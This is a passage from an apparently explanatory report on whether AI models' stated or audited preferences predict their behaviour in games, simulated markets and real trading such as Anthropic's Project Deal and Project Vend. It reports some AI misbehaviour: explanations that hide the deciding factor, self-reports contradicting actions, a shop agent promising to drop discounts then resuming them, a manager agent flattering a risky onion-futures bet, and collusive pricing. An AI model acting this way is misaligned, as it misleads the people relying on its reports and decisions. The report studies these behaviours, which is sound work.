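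The forecasts failed when the researchers gave the models the correct probability for each patient. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, the earlier costs should have predicted the improvement, but the correlation was −0.26. The implied costs had also changed, and the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. Their decisions became more consistent, and a single set of costs matched 90 to 99% of them, but this set differed from the earlier one. Likewise, if the manufacturer's ordering system began to supply the odds of customs clearance, the agent's orders might become more consistent but harder to predict from its earlier orders.

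### When a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour

A model's description of itself sometimes predicts what it does. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of questionnaire in 11 models. One measured the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The other asked about the exact behaviour the researchers then tested, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game.

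The study ran each model under about 54 combinations of settings and prompts, and checked whether its questionnaire answers and its behaviour changed together. The correlations below, which are for the questionnaire about specific behaviour, therefore describe variation within a model and do not show whether a questionnaire can rank models.

| Behaviour | Questionnaire and task in one conversation | Separate conversations |
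|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with others' opinions (sycophancy) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes in word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In a single conversation, the correlation for the first three behaviours averaged 0.40, similar to the correlation between people's intentions and their actions. The Big Five traits predicted none of the three, with correlations of 0.07 at most.

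When the questionnaire and the task are in one conversation, the model's answers are part of its input during the task, so it may follow them. This seems to have happened with sycophancy. The models described themselves similarly in both conditions, but their behaviour in one condition had no overall relation to their behaviour in the other. Qwen 235B's behaviour almost reversed between conditions, with a correlation of −0.96. Answering the questionnaire had apparently changed how the models behaved. A deployed agent does not normally have its audit answers in its input, so the separate conversations are the more relevant test.

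The link between questionnaire answers and behaviour held up better where behaviour depended less on the conversation. Stereotyped associations hardly changed between conditions, and their link with the questionnaire also held, although it was negative. Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it. A forecaster could still use this link, because a stable relationship allows prediction even when a model's answers misdescribe its behaviour.

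In both conditions, the models' answers about risk were only weakly linked to their risk-taking in play, the behaviour closest to what a coin-flip audit tests. Noise may be part of the reason, since the correlation between the two conditions was only 0.23 for the models' answers and 0.41 for their play. If these figures are treated as reliabilities, measurement error limits the correlation between answers and play to about 0.31.

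Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link overall when the conversations were separate. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 characters to play. This made their self-descriptions more stable but did not restore the link in any of the other nine models. An agent told to play a prudent accountant might therefore describe itself as prudent without buying more prudently.

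### Fifteen tests and three games

Axel Abels, Elias Fernández Domingos and Tom Lenaerts found in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that instructions that name priorities directly have a clearer effect. They mainly asked whether preferences from isolated choices predict how a model plays when its results also depend on another player. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

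The isolated choices came from 15 instruments, ten established in economics and psychology and five new. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient, and in others it chose between tokens for itself and money for an environmental cause.

The games lasted one to five rounds, and each player received ten tokens per round. The model's partner was a simple program, and the prompt told the model what rule the program followed. In the public goods game, contributing tokens left the contributor worse off but helped the partner. In the collective-risk game, both players could lose some of their tokens if their combined contributions were too low. In the common-pool game, both drew on a shared stock that could collapse. Choices also had a stated effect on the environment.

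Abels and colleagues assume that the model values an outcome at

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

where X is its own tokens, Y the partner's tokens and E the environmental result. The weights m, q and e apply to tokens, inequality and the environment, and their sizes add up to one. A negative q means that the model likes inequality. The altruism share, a, runs from 0 for a model that counts only its own tokens to 1 for a model that counts only its partner's.

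Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives the partner 0.8. A model that contributes all ten loses 4 tokens and gives the partner 8. If inequality and the environment do not matter, contributing is worthwhile when 8a > 4(1 − a), or when a is above one-third.

However, contributions do not depend only on altruism. If the partner copies the model's previous move, contributing ten tokens costs 4 now but brings in 8 in the next round. A selfish model that plans ahead would contribute everything until the last round, so a low contribution could be a sign of poor planning. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the preferences together with five features of the model's decision-making. The probability of an action is

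P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P(full) + ωP(one)] + ε/11

Here ε is the chance that the model picks one of the 11 possible moves at random, and ω is the chance that it chooses based only on the current round. P(full) is the softmax probability of a move based on its value over all remaining rounds, and P(one) is the same probability based on its value in the current round alone. The other three features are how closely choices follow these values, how much later rounds count, and how strongly the model tends to repeat its last move.

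Without instructions about priorities, all three models had an altruism share of about one-half in the isolated choices but close to zero in every game. In the example above, a model with a share of one-half would contribute all ten tokens, and a model with a share close to zero would contribute none. The weight on the environment was also high in the isolated choices and much lower in the games, while inequality mattered little in either.

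This gap also appeared in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot fully explain it. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than the isolated choices predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

The models may not have been valuing the same things in both settings. Some of the isolated choices involved a non-profit organisation or the retirement of EU emission permits, whereas the games used abstract environmental units. The games also involved a partner who could contribute, rather than a passive recipient. Preferences did not carry over from these tests to these games, but the results do not establish whether the tests or the games better represent the models' values.

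Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 profiles that described priorities in words, such as caring only about their own tokens or caring equally about equality and the environment. For the 23 profiles that implied definite weights, they compared the inferred weights with the intended ones. The correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the isolated choices. The isolated choices were thus a better guide to broad priorities the models had been told to follow than to the models' default preferences.

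The exact strength of a priority was harder to predict. When models were told to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.95 in the isolated choices and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

Finally, Abels and colleagues fitted their equations to one game and used them unchanged to predict choices in another. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model, first game and second game, these predictions were more accurate than those for an ideal player that pursued the instructed priorities perfectly. They were slightly less accurate in the other three. Equations fitted to the collective-risk game best predicted choices in the other two games, perhaps because that game shares features with both. A model's weights for tokens and the environment were also generally closer between two games than between a game and the isolated choices.

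This is good evidence that choices in one game help predict choices in another, but it does not measure how much better they predict than isolated choices do. The transfer between games was found in models given instructions, while the failed forecasts from isolated choices involved models given none. The games also shared a format, with the same ten tokens per round, similar wording and a partner whose rule the model knew, which may explain some of the transfer. Unlike the partners in these games, a real supplier does not announce its strategy and may change it.

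### Predicting from words and from past choices

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' explanations with their earlier choices more directly. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For each model and type of option, the researchers estimated the weight of each attribute from 400 problems and then predicted the model's choices on 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time.

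Freedman and Toni also asked the models which attribute had mattered most. The answer agreed with the estimated weights in 61.0% of cases, and some of the disagreements were near-ties. In 314 cases where the answer and the weights disagreed, they removed one attribute and asked the model to choose again. Removing the attribute with the largest estimated influence changed 59.2% of the choices, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The models' explanations were partly right, but the weights estimated from their past choices more often identified what mattered.

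An explanation can also leave out the deciding factor. In one scenario from Gu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 chose a very attractive partner for a man called Peter and a better-paid one for a woman called Kate, though all other details were the same. It justified the choice for Kate by compatibility and did not mention gender.

But past choices don't always predict later decisions either. The 15 instruments that failed to predict how models played the games had recorded choices rather than statements. The costs inferred from diagnoses no longer predicted decisions once the prompt included a probability. Past choices predicted best when the new problems had the same form as the old ones, as in the comparison of drugs and software. How closely the test resembles the task seems to matter at least as much as whether the model answers with words or with choices.

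The agent's choices among realistic supplier quotes would probably predict its orders for the manufacturer better than a coin flip or its own account of its priorities. The engineers could also ask it to estimate the odds in a separate conversation, which would help them distinguish caution from pessimism. They would have to repeat the exercise if they changed the information the ordering system gives the agent, even if only to improve it.

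## Procurement, inventory and trading in simulated markets

Simulated markets let researchers watch an agent buy, set prices and trade over many rounds. The payoffs are hypothetical, so no one's money is at risk, but the agent still has to gather information and deal with the results of its earlier choices. Most studies of these markets test only whether an agent behaves differently when its instructions assign it an attitude, such as caution. They don't test whether a model's default preference, measured in an audit, predicts what it does in the market, which is what a manufacturer needs to know if its instructions don't mention risk.

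### A procurement task with hidden information

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) includes three business tasks in which an agent must learn how its environment works by trial and error. In the procurement task, the agent has a fixed budget and a list of deals, each offering one or more products at a given price. Some deals have a minimum order or an upfront fee. The agent does not know how effective each product is, but in each of 100 rounds it proposes a purchase plan and learns how many workers the plan would support.

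The products fall into categories. Those in the same category can replace one another, but the workers need something from every category. For each category, the simulation multiplies the quantity of each product by its effectiveness and adds up the results. If these totals are S₁ to Sₖ, then

workers supported = (S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₖ)^(1/k)

If a plan's totals in three categories are 2, 8 and 32, it supports 8 workers, the cube root of their product (512). A plan with 14 in each category has the same sum but supports 14 workers. The agent's score is the number of workers its best plan supports, divided by the largest number the budget allows.

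One run at the hardest level, with 100 products in ten categories, used OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The agent could look up the deals, its budget and its earlier results, and write notes for later rounds. By the eighth round, it had noted that 82 units of the first deal and 125 of the second had worked best, and that further exploration "does not seem advantageous". It submitted that plan again, having already used it in three of the seven earlier rounds. It finished with a score of 0.18, so its best plan supported less than a fifth of the workers the budget could have.

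The agent kept a known result instead of trying an uncertain one, which an observer could mistake for risk aversion. A bad trial would not have hurt its final result, because only the best plan counted. The instructions did not mention this rule or the number of rounds, but they called thorough exploration critical. When Fish and colleagues gave another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, both missing facts, it did not consistently explore more. They attribute o3-mini's behaviour to overconfidence. Anyone inferring preferences from a purchasing agent's orders has to rule out this kind of poor search first.

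At the hardest level, o3-mini averaged 68 out of 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55 and GPT-4o averaged 9. The newest models with published results are from April 2025. Of these, o4-mini scored 96 at the easiest level and 61 at the hardest, and GPT-4.1 scored 73 and 11.

The other two tasks also have correct answers. In the scheduling task, the agent assigns workers to jobs without knowing who suits which job. After each attempt, it learns of some worker-job pairs that would suit each other better than their current matches. A simple rule that fixes one of these mismatches, chosen at random, scored 76 at the hardest level, while the best of the three original models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 36. In the pricing task, the agent sets prices for up to ten products while demand shifts in a predictable pattern. With ten products, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 59% of the highest possible profit in the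 last 50 rounds.

A different benchmark, *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), tested newer models on when to spend more. Some tasks require a more expensive option, while the agent can solve others cheaply with the evidence it already has. Of seven AI agents, the programming agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had the best result. It succeeded in 96% of the tasks that reward saving but only 54% of those in the group that tests spending more. The gap could reflect a default preference for saving or poor judgement about when a task needs more resources, and success rates cannot separate the two.

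### Trade-offs without a correct answer

Fish and colleagues also designed "litmus tests", which measure how a model resolves a trade-off with no correct answer. In one, an agent assigns four workers to tasks of different sizes over 30 rounds. The company pays workers by the size of their tasks, but its revenue also depends on how productive they are. The agent's instructions are to maximise revenue and to minimise differences in total pay, with no guidance on how to weigh the two goals, so its choices show a default preference.

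Suppose two workers have productivities of 1 and 19, and each of two rounds has one task of size 10 and one of size 30. Always giving the larger task to the more productive worker brings in 2 × (10 × 1 + 30 × 19) = 1,160, but one worker earns 20 and the other 60. Swapping the tasks in the second round gives each worker 40 but reduces revenue by 31%, to 800. The reduction is about the same in the actual test. The highest-revenue plan scores 1 and the equal-pay plan scores 0.

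| Model | Revenue (1) or equal pay (0) | Implied yearly interest rate | Collusive (1) or competitive (0) pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 11.9% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 8.0% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 7.0% | 0.71 |

A model could also score between the two goals because it did the task badly, so Fish and colleagues reran the task with one goal at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o came close to the best possible result on each goal, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, so its score of 0.33 may partly reflect mistakes. Claude's score fell from 0.16 to 0.01 when equal pay was the only goal, which suggests it had deliberately compromised. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, so it had treated the two goals almost as if equal pay were the only one.

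The interest rates in the table come from an ordinary stylised audit, in which the model chooses between $100 now and a larger sum later. A lower rate means more patience. In the pricing test, two agents running on the same model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Comparing these two columns seems to be the closest anyone has come to checking a default preference measured in an audit against behaviour in a simulated market.

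The more patient models priced more collusively. Economic theory predicts this, because a patient seller cares more about the future profits it would lose if undercutting a rival started a price war. But three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has little statistical power. The models' ranking by patience also depends on the length of the delay. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which priced much less collusively than GPT-4o, was the more patient of the two for delays of six months and five years.

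The differences in patience also seem too small to matter in the simplest textbook case. Suppose two sellers of identical goods can share the market's profit equally in every round, or one can undercut the other, take the whole profit once and earn nothing afterwards. If a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars now, sharing is at least as good when

½ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ ½

Even if each round lasted a year, Claude's rate of 11.9% would give a discount factor δ of 1/1.119, or 0.89. By this calculation, all three models were patient enough to collude fully, so patience would not explain why Claude's prices were closer to the competitive level.

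### Risk attitudes in a supply chain

Researchers often study inventory decisions with the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next one up the chain. Deliveries take time, and *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) notes that many players fail to account for beer they have ordered but not yet received. They then order too much, and a small change in customer demand can cause growing swings in orders further up the chain, known as the bullwhip effect.

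*A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm* tested how assigned risk attitudes affect inventory decisions by comparing risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents with agents given no risk attitude. The risk-averse agents tended to hold as much stock as possible. The other three groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they focused on maximising their own profit. Because this comparison did not distinguish neutral agents from risk-seeking ones, it does not show that the models were risk neutral by default. The risk-averse agents amplified swings in orders much less when members of the supply chain shared information.

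Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, ran a similar experiment over 24 rounds. Orders swung most when the agents were risk averse and least when they were risk neutral. However, the researchers defined risk aversion as putting the safety of the stock first and over-ordering to avoid running out. The result therefore shows mainly that the agents followed a description of how to order, not that a general dislike of risk leads an agent to hold more stock.

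A seller can hold extra stock without being risk-averse. In Wang, Hong and colleagues' game, each unsold unit costs 0.5 per round and each unit of unmet demand costs 1. Suppose a seller faces these costs for a single round, and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. Average demand is 4, but a risk-neutral seller would stock 5 or 6, because each unit of shortage costs twice as much as each unit of surplus. Risk aversion should reduce stock in businesses where goods spoil and shortages carry no penalty, because unsold goods are then the main risk. Even with an accurate measure of an agent's risk aversion, a tester would therefore need to know the costs of surplus and shortage to predict whether the agent will overstock or understock.

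In an experiment on people, risk-averse teams also caused a larger bullwhip effect than risk-seeking teams (*Testing the impact of risk attitude on the Bullwhip effect*). AI agents' orders can vary from run to run even when demand and the state of the supply chain are identical, so researchers need repeated runs to separate the effect of risk attitude from this variation.

### Assigned attitudes in auctions and stock trading

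*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) assigned risk attitudes to agents by describing a certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral agent, for example, was told, "You would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10." The agents then bid in second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid in these auctions is the item's value to the bidder, whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. If an item is worth $50 to a bidder and the best rival bid is $40, any bid above $40 gains $10, while a bid of $35 gains nothing. If the best rival bid is $60, bidding $65 wins the item at a loss of $10.

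The assigned attitudes nevertheless changed the bids. Agents with no assigned attitude bid 2.67 below the correct amount on average, on the study's scale. Risk-averse agents bid 4.71 below it, and an instruction to be risk seeking made Claude bid 8.40 above it. So telling an agent how it values a coin toss can affect its behaviour in a market, even where it should make no difference. But this instruction was in the prompt while the agent was bidding, so a default preference measured in a separate audit might have much less effect.

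Comparing agents assigned a risk attitude with agents given none can also suggest a model's default attitude. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), agents acting as sellers set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept in an auction. Agents told to seek risk set higher reserves, but agents told to avoid risk set reserves close to those of agents with no assigned attitude. The default looked cautious in this auction, whereas in the inventory study the agents with no assigned attitude resembled the neutral and risk-seeking ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that one model's default changes between tasks, but neither justifies calling models cautious in general.

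The terms of a market can also strongly affect how much risk agents take. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) simulated a market in which agents bet on whether an event would happen. Half the agents were assigned a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one. When the event was two years away, they put about 17% of their wealth into the market without interest, and about 62% when it paid interest on their bets. The mix of assigned risk tolerances was the same in both cases, so an observer who took the 17% as a measure of caution would have badly underestimated how much the agents would bet when they could earn interest.

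*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep to an assigned profile over a longer period. It simulated trading in five American stocks throughout 2024, with 32 agents for each of four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. Some agents traded on price trends and others on companies' financial accounts. Every ten trading days, each agent reviewed its results and could switch styles.

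Half the agents had a loss-averse profile. In theory, loss-averse investors stick with their current style after a loss because they hope to recover the money. Li and colleagues therefore scored each agent by how much its returns had fallen in the periods just before it chose to keep its style. In all four models, agents with the loss-averse profile scored significantly higher than those without it. A randomly chosen agent with the profile had a 76 to 84% chance, depending on the model, of scoring higher than a randomly chosen agent without it.

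Other profiles had less effect. Agents that were supposed to follow the majority did so reliably only in Qwen, and agents that were supposed to respond to the better returns of the other style did so reliably only in GPT-4o-mini. A fourth profile, which should have moved agents towards company accounts when prices looked wrong, had no reliable effect in any model. The two positive results are weak evidence, because both had p-values of 0.04 and 12 tests of these other profiles would produce 0.6 significant results on average by chance alone.

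The test can detect all four tendencies, since simple rule-based traders showed each of them clearly. When Li and colleagues removed the profiles and divided the agents at random, no differences appeared, so the loss-averse profile did change behaviour. However, the profiles described how to make trading decisions as well as what the agent believed, so the effect may come partly from following directions. They did not measure how loss averse the models were without a profile. The simulation used historical prices, so the agents could not move the market or respond to one another's trades.

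### Bubbles in experimental asset markets

In other experiments, the agents' own orders set the price. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a design that often produces bubbles among people. Traders start with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest per round, and each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 rounds, the experimenter buys back every share for 14 units. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a risk-neutral trader values a share at 14 throughout.

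In 19 markets with human traders, the average price differed from this value by about 21 units (the square root of the mean squared gap). The gap was less than 1 unit in markets made up entirely of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o agents, and about 5 units for GPT-3.5. Grok-2 agents produced a bubble and a crash, as people often do, though much smaller ones. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that mixed all six models. Prices stayed near the correct value in two and formed a bubble in the third.

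Later work showed that models are not always so restrained. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran almost the same market over 20 rounds with 14 models. Prices were almost exactly 14 in DeepSeek V3's market, but typically more than 10 units away from that in the markets of GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B. With Llama 3.3 70B, a newer version of the same Llama model, prices stayed within about 0.2 units of 14, so results for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

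Like human investors, the agents also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost value, and they expected recent price rises to continue. Their trades followed their price forecasts much more closely than human investors' trades do, probably because, as Ouyang and Sui point out, each agent's input already contains its forecast when it writes its order. Ouyang and Sui also found that instructions to suppress these habits made bubbles smaller and instructions to amplify them made bubbles larger, which is again evidence about assigned behaviour.

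A model's behaviour in one market may not even predict its behaviour in the same market with different traders. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six agents forecast the price of an asset and earn more for accurate forecasts. The price depends on the forecasts themselves:

price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the asset's fundamental value. If all six forecast 100, the price is about 98, so a shared high forecast nearly comes true. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment formed bubbles. Among the models, o3 and o3-mini always formed bubbles, while Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 and GPT-5 Mini stayed very close to 60.

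Saxena and colleagues then put a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, which tend to form bubbles. Both models began by forecasting 60 and then followed the trend. This was sensible because if five agents forecast 100 and one forecasts 60, the price is about 92, and a forecast that misses by more than 7 earns nothing. Gemini 3 Flash earned more than GPT-5 Mini, partly by predicting the other agents' forecasts, but it also made prices more volatile. In markets with six different models, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the models formed bubbles in markets made up of their own copies.

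The information agents receive can have an equally strong effect. In Ross, So and colleagues' *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), agents could see an estimate of an asset's fair value, and their trades pushed the price towards it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded more conservatively than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, placing smaller orders for the same gap between price and value. Despite this caution, only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction when every agent also read false commentary that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

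None of these market studies measured the models' risk attitudes separately. Henning and colleagues gave their human traders a short risk test between rounds but report no such test for the models. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio audit did not include a market. No published study appears to have audited a model with lotteries and then tested the same model, without an assigned risk attitude, in a simulated market.

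Henning and colleagues' market would suit such a study, because a trader's attitude to risk implies a particular share price. Suppose a risk-averse trader values each dividend at 10% less than its average, or 0.63 instead of 0.7. With 30 dividends and the final payment of 14 still to come, a share is worth about 12.9 to this trader, and its value rises to 14 by the end. Risk aversion should therefore keep prices somewhat low, whereas a bubble usually depends on what traders expect others to pay. Prices in Gemini 1.5 Pro's market were well below 14 before recovering. Henning and colleagues suggest that the model may have misunderstood the task or behaved erratically, but caution about the dividends could produce a similar pattern. Lottery choices from the same model would have helped distinguish these explanations.

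## Agents that trade real goods and money

Several companies have let AI agents sell goods or invest money for real people. These trades are better evidence of field-revealed preferences than simulated ones, because someone gains or loses from them. But none of the companies reports running a stylised audit of its agents first, and the results also reflect the agents' skill, instructions and luck.

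### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned each employee's answers into instructions for their agent and gave each employee a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

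Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. Only one was real, and participants did not learn which until the end. In the real market, more than 500 items were listed, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then handed over the goods.

Every agent in the real market, and in one of the other three, ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the remaining two markets, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, people with Opus did not systematically have better goods or firmer instructions. The same items were also on sale in every market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. It fitted this equation to 782 deals from all four markets:

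price = item effect + market effect + s × (seller has Opus) + b × (buyer has Opus) + error

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The item effect accounts for a bicycle being worth more than a book, and the market effect accounts for any general difference in prices between markets. The estimates were $2.68 for s and −$2.45 for b, so for the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The markets with only Opus agents cannot show a difference between models, but they provide more prices for each item, which makes the estimates more precise.

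The average price was about $20, so each advantage was worth 12 to 13% of the price. When both sides used Opus, the two advantages nearly cancelled out, and the price was only $0.23 higher than when both used Haiku. A model's bargaining results therefore depend on which model it faces. In one case, the same buyer got a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents decided which deals took place. If Opus was better at finding promising deals, the estimates may overstate its advantage in bargaining. Nobody carried out the deals in the two mixed markets, so the comparison between models is based on hypothetical sales of real goods.

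A seller can get higher prices by holding out for more, at the risk of selling nothing. Holding out does not seem to explain Opus's advantage, because its users completed about two more deals each than Haiku's users did.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, but chance could easily produce that split. A manufacturer might likewise be satisfied with a purchasing agent that regularly pays too much.

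### Requested bargaining styles

Some participants wanted their agent to be friendly, while one told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the aggressive instructions. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, but this difference was also not significant.

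This comparison is weaker than the one between models, because participants chose their own bargaining style. The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as switching from Haiku to Opus did. A 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which Anthropic cites, found that people's prompts did affect their agents' results.

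The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy, and it haggled over a bicycle in that voice. Tone doesn't necessarily change the price, but the asking prices that participants gave their agents did affect the deals.

Project Deal cannot show whether an audit predicts how agents trade, because Anthropic did not measure the risk attitudes of the agents or their users. The participants were also volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and companies bargaining over large contracts may behave very differently.

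Because the interviews were short, purchases could also give a misleading picture of preferences. One agent bought its user a snowboard that suited his taste but was identical to one he already owned. Another participant let her agent buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Because she left the choice to the agent, this rare real purchase might reflect a model's default preference, but a single purchase is very weak evidence.

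### Project Vend

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent dealt with real customers for months. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent was to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

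The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, offered discounts to people who asked, and gave some goods away. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

At least some of the agent's decisions reflect poor judgement rather than a preference. Valuing customers' satisfaction above profit could explain the discounts, but it does not explain why the agent failed to sell the soft drink, since that sale would have pleased the customer and earned about $85.

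The agent's statements were also a poor guide to its actions. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all of its customers were Anthropic staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

In the second phase, the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers these procedures among the most effective changes. Prices rose, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. But Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, so we cannot credit the improvement to the newer models alone.

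Anthropic also added a second agent as the shopkeeper's manager. The shop then gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits. Each refund or credit cost the shop the full price of an item. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anyone who measured only discounts would have concluded that the agents had become much tougher.

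One incident resembled the gambles in an audit. An employee proposed that the shop fix the January price of a large quantity of onions. The manager drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the shop would pay the employee the difference if the price rose and receive it if the price fell. The manager had found prices from $0.50 to $0.80. If those two extremes were equally likely, the shop would either win or lose $60, for an expected gain of zero. A risk-averse trader would refuse such a bet, but the manager called the idea brilliant. It cancelled the plan only when another employee pointed out that American law bans trading in onion futures. The manager may have been indifferent to the risk, but it may also have overlooked it or been eager to agree.

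Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because the models made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. It did not test this explanation, for example by having a model with different training run the shop. Customers could also mislead the shopkeeper. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the manager, and the shopkeeper ended up announcing that a human colleague was the new chief executive.

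Before Project Vend, Andon Labs had tested models in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that agents could outperform people in the simulation but did much worse in the real shop. He thought the main reason was that people could talk to the real agent, whereas other AI models played the customers in the simulation. His comparison is informal, but it suggests that even a test built around the same job can miss what matters most in practice. More such comparisons are possible, since agents were already running seven real vending machines by the time of Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

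### Position sizes and profits in live trading

Live trading tests use current market prices, but not always real money. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by the research company Nof1, describes Alpha Arena, a contest that began in October 2025. Six models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money, using the same prompt and data. The table combines final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* with behaviour that Nof1 observed in trial runs and early in the contest.

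| Model | Final balance | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | Largest positions, highest stated confidence |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | Wide limits for taking profits and losses |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | Rarely bet on falling prices |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | Most trades |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | Usually the fewest trades |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | Lowest stated confidence, much smaller positions than Qwen |

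Position sizes, like purchases, can reflect beliefs as well as risk attitude. Suppose a trader takes a position worth L times its account. It expects a return of m on the position, with a standard deviation of s, and wants to maximise

Lm − ½γL²s²

where γ is its risk aversion. The best position is L = m/(γs²). If s is 5%, a trader that expects a 1% return and has a γ of 2 should choose L = 0.01/(2 × 0.0025) = 2. A trader that expects 2% and has a γ of 4 should choose exactly the same position, although it is twice as risk averse. Qwen may therefore have taken large positions because it was confident, not because it liked risk. Nof1's prompt also told the models to tie the size of a position to their confidence.

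Position size is an imperfect measure of risk. In one trade, Claude borrowed money to buy about $67,000 of bitcoin with an account worth about $10,300. But it also set an automatic sale that would limit the loss to about $1,000 unless the price fell too fast.

Profits say even less about risk attitude. Suppose the average return on each dollar traded is μ from skill plus ε from luck. The return on the account is then roughly

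r = L(μ + ε)

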